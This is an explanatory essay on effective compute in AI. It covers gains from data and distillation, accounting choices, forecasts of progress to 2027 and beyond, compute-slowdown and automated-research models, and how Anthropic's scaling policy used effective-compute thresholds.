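They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. It roughly matched Llama 2 7B with about a seventh of the training compute, scoring slightly lower on the basic tests and higher on MMLU. But Meta had trained Llama 2 7B far past the compute-optimal point. By the corrected scaling law, that difference alone accounts for a factor of about 1.8, which leaves roughly 4× for better data and any differences in recipe.

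*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, made the link to benchmarks explicit. The researchers took practice questions from ten standard tests, ranked web documents by their similarity to those questions and kept the closest matches. After training more than 500 models, they estimated a gain of 2.1× over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7× over unfiltered text. (Dividing the two implies that DCLM-Baseline is about 2.2× better than unfiltered text, which fits the narrow range that Gundlach and colleagues describe.)

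Models trained on text chosen for the ten tests did best on those tests but lost some broader ability. When the researchers instead chose text to match 39 other tests, the models still equalled or beat the baselines on the original ten. The gain from selecting data is therefore partly general and partly specific to the targeted tests.

The best amount of filtering also changed with scale. The researchers recommend keeping the best 3% of text at 10²⁰ FLOP but 30% at 10²³ FLOP, which is beyond the range they tested. This supports Patel and Han's warning that small models gain the most from strict selection, and is a good reason not to apply their 12× figure to a frontier model.

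A rough breakdown of nanochat's 600-fold saving over GPT-2 also gives data the largest share. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes 8× to better data, 5× to better learning algorithms, 6× to cheaper hardware and 2.5× to programs that use the hardware better. The first two are close to Patel and Han's separate gains, but the author chose all four to multiply to 600.

Better data probably accounts for at least half of the gains that small models have made on standard tests since 2019. Whether it accounts for most of the gains in frontier models is much less certain, because their developers use kinds of data that no public experiment has covered and train at scales where filtering seems to matter less.

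### Why loss can't separate better data from better use of data

Ho and colleagues had the number of training tokens for each model but no measure of how good the text was. Suppose each token of a new dataset teaches a model q times as much as a token of the old one, and a new training method learns s times as much from any token. The data penalty in the scaling law is then

B / (q × s × D)^β

Only the product q × s affects the loss, so doubling it with better text gives the same loss as doubling it with a better optimizer. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change either the text or the methods while keeping the other fixed. Adding more published models to the analysis wouldn't separate them, because laboratories usually adopt new text and new methods at around the same time.

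Comparisons of datasets also need a common test, because some text is easier to predict and each model's loss on its own training text is therefore a poor measure of data quality. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) compares DCLM with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, by measuring loss on the same outside texts. The model trained on DCLM had the lower loss in all 77 pairs of models with similar sizes and budgets. Different outside texts might have produced a different result, since a model does better on text that resembles its training data.

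Loss can also miss improvements in data altogether. A developer who adds worked mathematics problems may greatly improve a model's mathematics scores without improving its predictions of Wikipedia articles. The loss-based rate of about 3× a year may therefore leave out much of the progress that benchmarks show. It would also include any gains from a drift towards training text that resembles Wikipedia, which aren't progress in the same sense.

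### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Ordinary training text shows the student which token came next. A teacher can also provide the probability it gave to every other token, so the student learns more from each example.

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, applied distillation to BERT, Google's 2018 language model. Their student was 40% smaller and 60% faster, and kept 97% of BERT's measured language ability. According to Epoch AI, training the student took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That looks like an efficiency gain of about 33×, but the true figure is somewhat lower because a version of BERT that only matched the student would have needed less compute than the original.

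The saving disappears if we count the teacher. Training BERT and one student takes 103% of BERT's compute, so a developer who wanted only a model of that quality would have done better to train BERT alone. Distillation can still save compute if many students share a teacher. The table compares the total compute with the amount needed to train each model from scratch at BERT's full compute.

| Number of students | Teacher plus students (BERT = 1) | Training each from scratch | Gain |
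|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1 | 0.97× |
| 2 | 1.06 | 2 | 1.9× |
| 10 | 1.3 | 10 | 7.7× |
| 100 | 4 | 100 | 25× |

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by fitting a formula for the student's performance. If a teacher already exists or will have many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a compute level that rises with the student's size. For a single student whose teacher also needs training, they generally recommend ordinary training.

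Running the teacher also takes compute. A teacher with N_T parameters performs about 2N_T operations for each token it processes, while training a student with N_S parameters takes about 6N_S. If the teacher is ten times as large as the student, it performs about 20N_S operations per token, more than three times as many as training the student takes. Databases that record only the final training run omit this compute, as well as the compute used to generate synthetic text.

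Distillation doesn't help in the same way at the frontier. Suppose the best existing model used 10²⁵ FLOP and distillation gives a gain of 30×. A student could match that model with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The usual multiplication would also give a student trained with 10²⁵ FLOP an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶, but no teacher of that quality exists for it to learn from. As a first approximation,

effective compute from distillation = the smaller of g × C and the teacher's compute

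Distillation reduces the compute a student model needs to reach a given capability, but only up to the teacher's level, where adding compute stops helping. To go further, a developer has to train a better teacher or train the student on something else, such as problems with answers that a program can check.

The limit is less strict in practice, because distillation can reduce the compute needed for one stage of a frontier model's training. Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites Qwen3's developers, who found that distilling from a large model took about a tenth of the chip time of reinforcement learning and gave their small models better results. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and receives a single number as a reward for the whole attempt, while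 in distillation the teacher model can provide feedback on every token.

Distillation can save a company compute even if it saves society as a whole nothing, because another company has already trained the teacher model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists learning from richer companies' models as one of three ways smaller developers gain efficiency, alongside copying published innovations and finding new ones faster. Measured progress in matching old capabilities will then look fast partly because frontier developers keep producing better teacher models.

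### Post-training and the cost of each answer

Post-training can improve a model greatly with little compute. Davidson and colleagues surveyed post-training techniques in 2023, including tool use and programs that call a model several times. Epoch AI estimates that each technique usually improves a model as much as a 5× to 30× increase in training compute would. These estimates are for models from GPT-4's generation or earlier. Developers have since built some of the same ideas into training, most importantly by teaching models to reason at length before they answer.

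In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated for Epoch AI that early reasoning models performed as well on tests such as GPQA and MATH as conventional models would have with roughly ten times the training compute. Epoch AI's page *AI software progress* describes the gain as comparable to the transformer's on at least some benchmarks. That is consistent with the 9.6× gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer in the conference version of their study.

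These gains vary by task. Writing out intermediate steps helps with multi-step problems, such as long calculations, but helps much less with recalling facts, such as a minor poet's birthplace. InstructGPT is a more extreme case, with a huge gain at following instructions and none on many other tests. The average gain therefore depends heavily on which tasks an analyst includes.

There is also little evidence on how fast post-training improves each year. The main published figure is Anthropic's estimate of 3× a year, which the company calls informal and gives no reasoning for.

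Reasoning also increases the compute needed for every answer. A developer might choose between teaching a model to reason and training a conventional model with ten times the compute. With compute-optimal training, the conventional model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, so it would need about 3.2 times as much compute to generate each token. If the reasoning model writes ten times as many tokens as the larger model, its answers take about three times as much compute.

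The developer saves compute on training but gradually loses the saving as people use the model. Under these assumptions, and ignoring the compute for reasoning training, the two options use the same total compute once the conventional model would have generated about four times as many tokens as the smaller model was trained on. After that, the larger conventional model uses less compute in total. If the reasoning model generated only three times as many tokens as the conventional model, the developer would never reach that point.

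In 2021, Andy Jones measured this trade-off between training compute and compute used during play in the board game Hex, where a program can use extra compute to examine possible moves before it plays. *Situational Awareness* reports that a model with one-tenth the training compute could make up the difference by using about 16 times as much compute (1.2 orders of magnitude more) during play.

Leopold Aschenbrenner used the result to suggest how much language models might gain from thinking for much longer. If a similar ratio held for them, four extra orders of magnitude of compute while answering would be worth about three in training, or roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Reasoning models did improve with longer thinking, as he suggested, but the ratio is much harder to carry over from Hex. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can check where a line of play leads. A language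 model writing a business plan has no such check and may use the extra compute to elaborate a mistake.

Aschenbrenner counts such gains separately from effective compute, as "unhobbling", meaning changes that let people use abilities a base model already has. These include training with human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, tools, longer inputs, and programs that make a model plan and check its work. On a set of real software problems, for example, GPT-4 solved about 2% alone and 14 to 23% as an agent in the Devin system.

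Keeping this category separate makes sense, because a rise from 2% to 14% has no obvious equivalent in training compute. Perhaps no amount of extra pre-training would have let GPT-4 run and test its own code without access to a computer. But the boundary has become harder to draw since Aschenbrenner wrote. Step-by-step reasoning began as a way of phrasing prompts, but developers now spend training compute on it. His example of longer inputs is also ambiguous, because he describes them as a large gain in compute efficiency.

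### Why GPT-5 could use less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training for a smaller model. An analyst who counted only pre-training would have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model.

On the Rosetta Stone scale, however, GPT-5 scores about 0.55 units higher. By that study's central estimate of how capability rises with compute, this difference corresponds to about 26 times as much training compute. Since actual training compute fell, the algorithmic factor must have grown more than 26-fold in six months.

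OpenAI's training methods are unlikely to have improved that much in half a year. More likely, the factor includes the effects of several things that the compute figure leaves out. GPT-5 can write long chains of reasoning, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Its training may also have benefited from earlier models' outputs. And Epoch AI thinks that, counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. The 26× figure is also rough, because it comes from Meta's LLaMA models, which don't reason at length.

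### Three ways of keeping the accounts

Analysts can combine everything except physical compute into one factor, split that factor into several, or also count the compute used for teacher models, experiments and failed runs. The choice makes a large difference for DistilBERT, for example.

| Account | DistilBERT's gain over BERT | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | about 33× | Estimating how cheaply others can match an existing model |
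| Several factors | about 33× from distillation, little from other methods | Explaining where progress came from |
| Total compute | 0.97× for a single student | Estimating what it takes to reach a capability for the first time |

A single factor is the easiest to estimate, because it requires only test scores and the compute used in final training runs. A government that wants to know when a small company could reproduce a dangerous capability might reasonably prefer it, since the company will use whatever teacher models and datasets it can get, regardless of who paid for them.

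Splitting progress into several factors makes its causes easier to understand. If most progress came from data, a developer might do well to hire more subject experts, and if it came from architecture, more machine-learning researchers. But Patel and Han's experiment shows that separately measured gains may not multiply, so this method requires testing changes together as well as individually.

It can also lead to double counting. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. When the company buys more chips, problems connecting them reduce utilisation to 40%, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might reasonably call this a 1.5× improvement in its methods. But an outsider who counts the operations in the training run has already included the benefit, and multiplying that count by the company's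 1.5× would include it twice. The author suspects that Dario Amodei's guess of 4× a year includes some gains of this kind.

Total compute comes closest to what a developer spends to advance the frontier. It would show whether GPT-5 took less compute to create than GPT-4.5 or whether OpenAI had moved the compute into experiments and post-training. Outsiders can rarely calculate it, because companies don't publish how much compute they use for experiments. Even with full records, a company would have to decide how to divide an experiment's compute among the later models that benefited from it, which is the same problem as dividing BERT's compute among its student models.

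## Forecasting with effective compute

Analysts forecast AI progress with effective compute by extending past growth rates a few years ahead and estimating what capabilities the total would produce. They assume that physical compute will keep growing, that training methods will keep getting more efficient, that the two gains multiply, and that each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute adds about as much capability as the one before it.

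In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner used this argument to forecast growth of 3 to 6 OOMs between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5. That would roughly repeat the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

### The forecast for 2027

Aschenbrenner thought 2 more OOMs of physical compute very likely, which would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought 3 OOMs plausible, with a cluster costing $100 billion or more. He extended the efficiency trend of half an OOM a year to get about 2 OOMs, with a range of 1 to 3. He expected improvements to become harder to find, but thought that fast-growing spending on researchers would make up for it.

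The two ranges add up to his forecast of 3 to 6 OOMs. His best guess of 5 is a little higher than his trends imply, because two trends of half an OOM a year give only 4 OOMs in four years. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 gives 4.8. He also wrote that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading laboratory in 2027 could train an equally good model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so this speedup is also about 5 OOMs.

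Aschenbrenner considered a shortage of text the most serious obstacle. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. At 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal model with GPT-4's compute needs about 8 trillion tokens. A model with 1,000 times as much compute needs about 265 trillion, or about nine times the deduplicated archive. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but he cited research that found almost no further benefit after 16 passes. He guessed that laboratories would get around the problem with synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but acknowledged "a very real chance things stall out".

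### The record so far

As of mid-2026, Grok 4, from July 2025, had the largest public estimate of training compute. The estimate is 24 times GPT-4's compute, a gain of 1.4 OOMs in a little over two years. That growth rate is between Aschenbrenner's half an OOM a year and the 5× (0.7 OOMs) a year that Epoch AI measures for frontier language models.

A gain of 2 OOMs over GPT-4 requires a training run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If frontier training compute had grown 5× a year since Grok 4, some company would have reached that by about June 2026, and 3 OOMs would follow in late 2027. No public estimate shows a run that large. Growth may have slowed. In February 2026, Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Alternatively, a company may have done a run that large without publishing enough for anyone to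 estimate its compute.

In 2024, outsiders could check the physical compute part of an effective compute forecast, but for most leading companies they no longer can. This also makes the algorithmic efficiency part harder to check, because analysts estimate efficiency from the improvement that physical compute doesn't explain.

Outsiders can still observe a model's capability and use it to estimate growth in effective compute. GPT-5 scores 1.05 units higher than GPT-4 on the Rosetta Stone scale, which by that study's central estimate corresponds to 2.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute in two years and five months. Steady growth toward the forecast of 5 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027 would have reached 2.5 by then, so by this estimate progress was on schedule.

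Capability has kept rising since GPT-5. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, the top score on its capability index. If frontier capability kept rising at the Rosetta Stone study's recent rate of 0.69 units a year, effective compute grew by another 1.9 OOMs in the 13 months after GPT-5, for a total of about 4.6. With the values of k from the three LLaMA families, the total ranges from 3.9 to 6.5. Effective compute may therefore have reached Aschenbrenner's best guess more than a year early.

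This supports the forecast less than it seems to. He was forecasting base models, without "unhobbling", while much of GPT-5's score comes from post-training, and companies don't publish enough to separate the base model's contribution from that of post-training. The conversion also assumes that every OOM adds the same amount of capability, so it can't test that assumption. Still, capability has improved at least as fast as someone who believed the forecast would have expected.

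### Compounding the uncertainty over four years

Growth in physical compute of 4× to 5× a year adds up to 2.4 to 2.8 OOMs over four years. Estimates of efficiency growth vary far more. The table compounds Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the two ends of his interval, and the older loss-based estimate of 3×. The last two columns assume that physical compute grows 4.5× a year.

| Efficiency growth per year | Efficiency gain in four years (OOMs) | Total with physical compute (OOMs) | Years to gain 5 OOMs | Years to repeat the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 |
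|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2 | 3.6 to 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 3× | 1.9 | 4.3 to 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 10× | 4.0 | 6.4 to 6.8 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 50× | 6.8 | 9.2 to 9.6 | 2.1 | 4.7 |

Uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency spans 5.6 orders of magnitude after four years, compared with 0.4 for physical compute. The efficiency uncertainty grows in proportion to time because an error in the estimated yearly rate repeats every year and doesn't average out.

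A forecaster who expects a capability to arrive 5 OOMs above GPT-4 would date it between spring 2025 and mid-2028, depending only on the assumed rate of efficiency improvement. The 5-OOM target is also uncertain. If efficiency improves 3× a year, raising the target from 4 OOMs to 8 moves the date from three and a half years after GPT-4 to seven.

The last column is much steadier. If efficiency improves 10× a year, and also did before GPT-4, then the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about 8 OOMs instead of 6. Another jump of that size would take more OOMs, but developers would also gain OOMs faster, and the two effects nearly cancel. So a forecaster predicting when the next jump of the same size will happen can be badly wrong about the rate of efficiency growth and still get roughly the right date.

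The cancellation works only if the rate of efficiency progress stays constant. If efficiency improved 3× a year before GPT-4 and 10× a year afterwards, repeating the jump would take 3.6 years. If the rates were reversed, it would take 7.2 years. For this kind of forecast, whether progress has sped up or slowed down matters more than how fast it is. The evidence of an acceleration since 2024 is only suggestive.

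### How much capability an order of magnitude buys

A forecaster also has to estimate how much more capable each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute makes AI systems. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measures this gain in standard deviations (SDs) of human ability within a profession. Someone one SD above the median is better than 84% of their colleagues, and someone five SDs above it would be slightly better than the best person in a profession of 2 million.

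The essay estimates that an OOM of better software yields about 1.2 SDs, along with three times as many copies of the model and 25% more speed. It is mostly about the period after AI systems match top human researchers, but its main evidence comes from GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's results on exams where the spread of human scores is known. Redwood Research estimates the gap between the two models at 1 to 1.5 OOMs of effective compute. The last column shows each exam gain divided by that gap.

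| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 (SDs) | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, reading and mathematics | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| GRE, quantitative | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| LSAT | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| AP Calculus | 1.9 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

OpenAI's early reasoning models fit the same figure. Performance on competitive programming and on a mathematics competition improved by about one SD from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, but a factor of ten between o1-preview and o1 is only a guess.

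Two other comparisons give much higher values. People with 12% larger brains have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher on average. A tenfold increase in brain volume is about 20 such steps, so ten times the training compute would be worth 6 SDs if compute corresponds to brain size. Other assumptions about that correspondence lower the estimate to about 3. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best during one training run, with less than three times the compute, which suggests 2 to 4 SDs per OOM. Both comparisons are weak. Brain size may correlate with IQ partly because healthier people have larger brains, and comparing two moments in one training run can make progress look faster than it would between separate runs.

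Redwood Research describes the result as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". Over 5 OOMs, a gain of 1.2 SDs per OOM would take an AI system from the level of a median professional to beyond the best person in a field of 2 million. The lowest value in the table would take it only into the top 5%. Both are large improvements, but only the higher rate would produce the expert-level systems that Aschenbrenner describes.

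The exchange rate probably isn't constant either. According to the essay, AI systems have historically moved through the top of the human range more slowly than the SD measure predicts. The essay suggests that in this range, each OOM instead improves a model's rank within a profession by a factor of 20. But this rule underestimates progress above that range, since the best Go programs are far better than any human could plausibly be. A forecaster could therefore be right about the number of OOMs and the average gain per OOM but still be wrong about when models pass the best humans.

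Exams are also easier for models than jobs are. A model can gain one SD on the LSAT and still be unable to manage a legal case for a month. This is one reason to measure capability by the length of task a model can finish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, does this using the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR found that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

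### If compute growth slows

The calculation so far adds physical compute and efficiency as if neither affected the other. But researchers need compute for experiments, and some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. If companies expanded their clusters more slowly, efficiency might also improve more slowly.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how large this effect could be. They write the time horizon Y as some function F of effective compute, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency multiplier:

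Y = F(A × C)

They then assume that experimental compute, E, is the only thing that drives progress in methods:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger β means that ideas become harder to find at a faster rate as methods improve, and a larger λ means that experiments are more productive. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Efficiency can therefore keep improving only if companies keep adding compute for experiments.

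If training and experimental compute grow together, effective compute grows 1 + λ/β times as fast as compute itself. The time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that F is a power law. Whitfill and colleagues conclude from this that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

For example, suppose that physical compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, so effective compute grows by 4.7 OOMs in four years. If physical compute's growth in OOMs per year halves and efficiency growth stays the same, the total falls to 3.3. If efficiency growth also halves, it falls to 2.4. A forecaster who treats the factors as independent would predict 3.3 and miss about 40% of the reduction.

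OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press, imply that its compute will grow at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Using these figures, Whitfill and colleagues project that models will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than the trend alone would suggest. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because a larger share of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. The projected dates extend the 2019–2025 trend, so they would be earlier if progress has since become faster, though there would still be a delay.

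The power law has some experimental support. Within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and one slope fitted both families well. The line flattened slightly at the top, and allowing for this lengthened the forecast delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

There is much less evidence that efficiency depends on compute. Compute, research staff and efficiency grew together during those years, so we can't tell from the trends which caused which. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck and acknowledge that this is contestable. They also tried a version of their model with human researchers as a second input, using estimates for OpenAI and staff growth of 1.6× a year. In that version, halving compute growth lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead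 of 50%. The result changes little because staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute.

#### The compute that past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the compute used for the original publication's experiments and estimates the speed of the hardware. The original transformer, for instance, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips.

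Nine of the innovations needed almost no training, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. For the rest, the compute used in experiments grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86× to 3.38×). Compute for the largest training runs grew 5× a year, so the experiments took up a shrinking share of leading companies' compute.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed with limited compute. Either a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He expects the same caps to matter more over time, since on current trends the median innovation in 2028 would need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

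The two studies suggest different conclusions, though they don't strictly conflict. Barnett's figures cover the compute used to demonstrate ideas that worked. They leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that companies kept secret, so they may understate how much compute progress requires. They may also overstate it, because researchers with less compute would have been more economical.

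His count also gives every innovation the same weight. The transformer, which produced by far the largest gain in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, would have fit easily within both limits. The work behind Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data would not have, at least as DeepMind did it, because the final model alone used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

A method that researchers discover with little compute may also need large training runs to yield much benefit, as the transformer did. If growth in physical compute slowed, the gains from such methods would stop growing, however many new ideas researchers had.

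Forethought adds that larger training runs make good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a margin researchers could hardly overlook. On this view, companies that keep increasing compute will keep finding new methods, and a forecaster shouldn't expect past rates of efficiency growth to continue if compute stops growing.

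### Automated research

The strongest reason to doubt that efficiency depends on compute growth is that AI systems might take over the research. Better methods would make the AI researchers smarter, or reduce the compute each one needs so that more could run at once, and they would then find further improvements on the same chips. Aschenbrenner suggests that millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an OOM a year, a decade of progress would be 5 OOMs from software alone.

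Whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to research. If doubling the total research effort so far doubles efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. The loop speeds up when returns are above 1, because each round of improvement supports a larger one, and dies out when they are below 1, because ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows.

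Ho reports in Epoch AI's newsletter that published estimates of the returns fall on both sides of 1. Many of them assume that efficiency has improved only 3× a year. He thinks 10× is closer, and that correcting this would raise the estimates several-fold and make runaway progress look much more likely. By the definition of returns, though, the correction should only about double them, since log 10 is 2.1 times log 3. That would still raise an estimate of 0.6 above the threshold of 1.

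The model with human researchers shows how much depends on this number. Suppose AI systems do all the research, their number grows in proportion to efficiency, and experimental compute stays fixed. Progress then speeds up only if

α × (λ/β) > 1

where α is the share of labour in producing new ideas. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use α = 0.67 and λ/β = 0.95. The product is 0.64, so progress slows down. If the 0.95 rests on efficiency growth of 3× a year and the true rate is 10×, λ/β is about 2 and the product is 1.3, so progress accelerates. The two rates are both well within the published estimates, and they give opposite answers.

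But Ho thinks existing models of automated research also err in the other direction. They credit past efficiency gains to research effort, or to effort and experiments together, when much of the gain may have come from using a few old innovations in ever larger training runs. If so, research was less productive than it appears, and automated researchers with a fixed amount of training compute would make slower progress than the models predict.

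He mentions ways around this bottleneck. AI researchers might discover methods that work much better at today's scale, though he asks why people haven't already found them. Progress that comes from better data may also depend less on scale, so a company might make substantial progress by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning. Forethought points out that scale dependence could even help the automated researchers. If some kinds of improvement are available at 10³² FLOP but not at 10²⁷, they would have more to discover in a loop that began at the larger scale.

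Weighing these, Ho considers runaway progress less likely than he did before looking into the question, but doesn't rule it out. He sees about a 15% chance of 5 OOMs of software progress in a year. Redwood Research's essay gives a median of 6 OOMs for the first year after full automation, if the company goes as fast as it can. The disagreement is mostly about how much a very large and capable research staff could do with the compute it already has, which nobody has tested in a large experiment.

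In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that there is a separate limit, because a company with millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. If that is hard, a million researchers may accomplish much less than a million times what one could.

Early signs suggest that AI systems are helping with software work. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged very-high-effort changes on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. This is evidence of more programming output, but a forecast of effective compute would need evidence that training methods are improving faster, which this finding doesn't provide.

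### Effective compute in Anthropic's safety policy

AI companies have also used effective compute in their safety frameworks. A company that tests its models for dangerous capabilities has to decide when a new model is different enough to need testing again. A threshold based on physical compute would miss improvements in methods, so Anthropic set its threshold as a multiple of effective compute.

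Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. A model met this standard if effective compute had increased 4× or more, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for improving its performance had accumulated. If physical compute grows 4.5× a year, effective compute grows fourfold in about 7.6 months when algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, and in 4.4 months when it rises tenfold. The two conditions would therefore have required testing about equally often.

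Anthropic also used effective compute to decide when to pause training. If a model needed stricter security than the company could provide, Anthropic would not train another model with equal or greater capabilities, defined as having at least as much effective compute. If a model was just short of a danger threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further scaling to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the next safeguards were ready.

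The October 2024 version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*, also used effective compute to set a threshold for AI systems that dramatically accelerate AI research. The threshold was for the effective compute of the world's most capable model to grow as much in one year as it would in two years at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024.

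Anthropic has since dropped the 4× trigger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, omits the section on capability assessment that contained the trigger. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes an additional analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but the policy sets no multiple for this judgement.

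Effective compute now appears there only as an illustration. Anthropic still has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which requires roughly double the normal rate of progress and a plausible case that automation is a substantial cause. In a footnote's example of doubling, compute and efficiency normally grow 3× each, so effective compute grows 9×, and twice that rate of progress would mean about 81×. If physical compute still grew 3×, efficiency would have to grow 27×. Both 3× and 27× are within Ho's interval for the current rate of efficiency growth, so outsiders using today's estimates could hardly tell whether a company had crossed the threshold.

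A company is much better placed to measure effective compute because it knows its own training compute and can still run its old methods. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, relative to a baseline model, on a weighted mix of code, science and other data relevant to dangerous capabilities.

Engineers could train models of different sizes with the old recipe and fit a curve of loss against compute on that mix of data. They would then use the curve to estimate how much compute the old recipe would need to match the new model, and divide that by the baseline model's compute. Using the same tokenization for every model would avoid one problem outsiders have when comparing losses.

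The answer would still be sensitive to small errors: with a loss exponent of 0.05, a 1% error in the loss could turn a measured 4× into 3.3× or 4.9×. The engineers would also have to extend the old curve beyond the largest run they had made with the old recipe, where scale-dependent innovations make the estimate least reliable. Changing the weights on code and science could also change whether a model crossed the threshold.

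Pre-training loss is also a weak predictor of what a model can do after further training. A model that improved mostly through reasoning training, as GPT-5 seems to have done, might become far more capable without reaching a 4× increase in effective compute. Anthropic had no metric for post-training gains, so its policy measured them in months. The company also called measuring effective compute an open research question and warned that it might replace effective compute as a metric.
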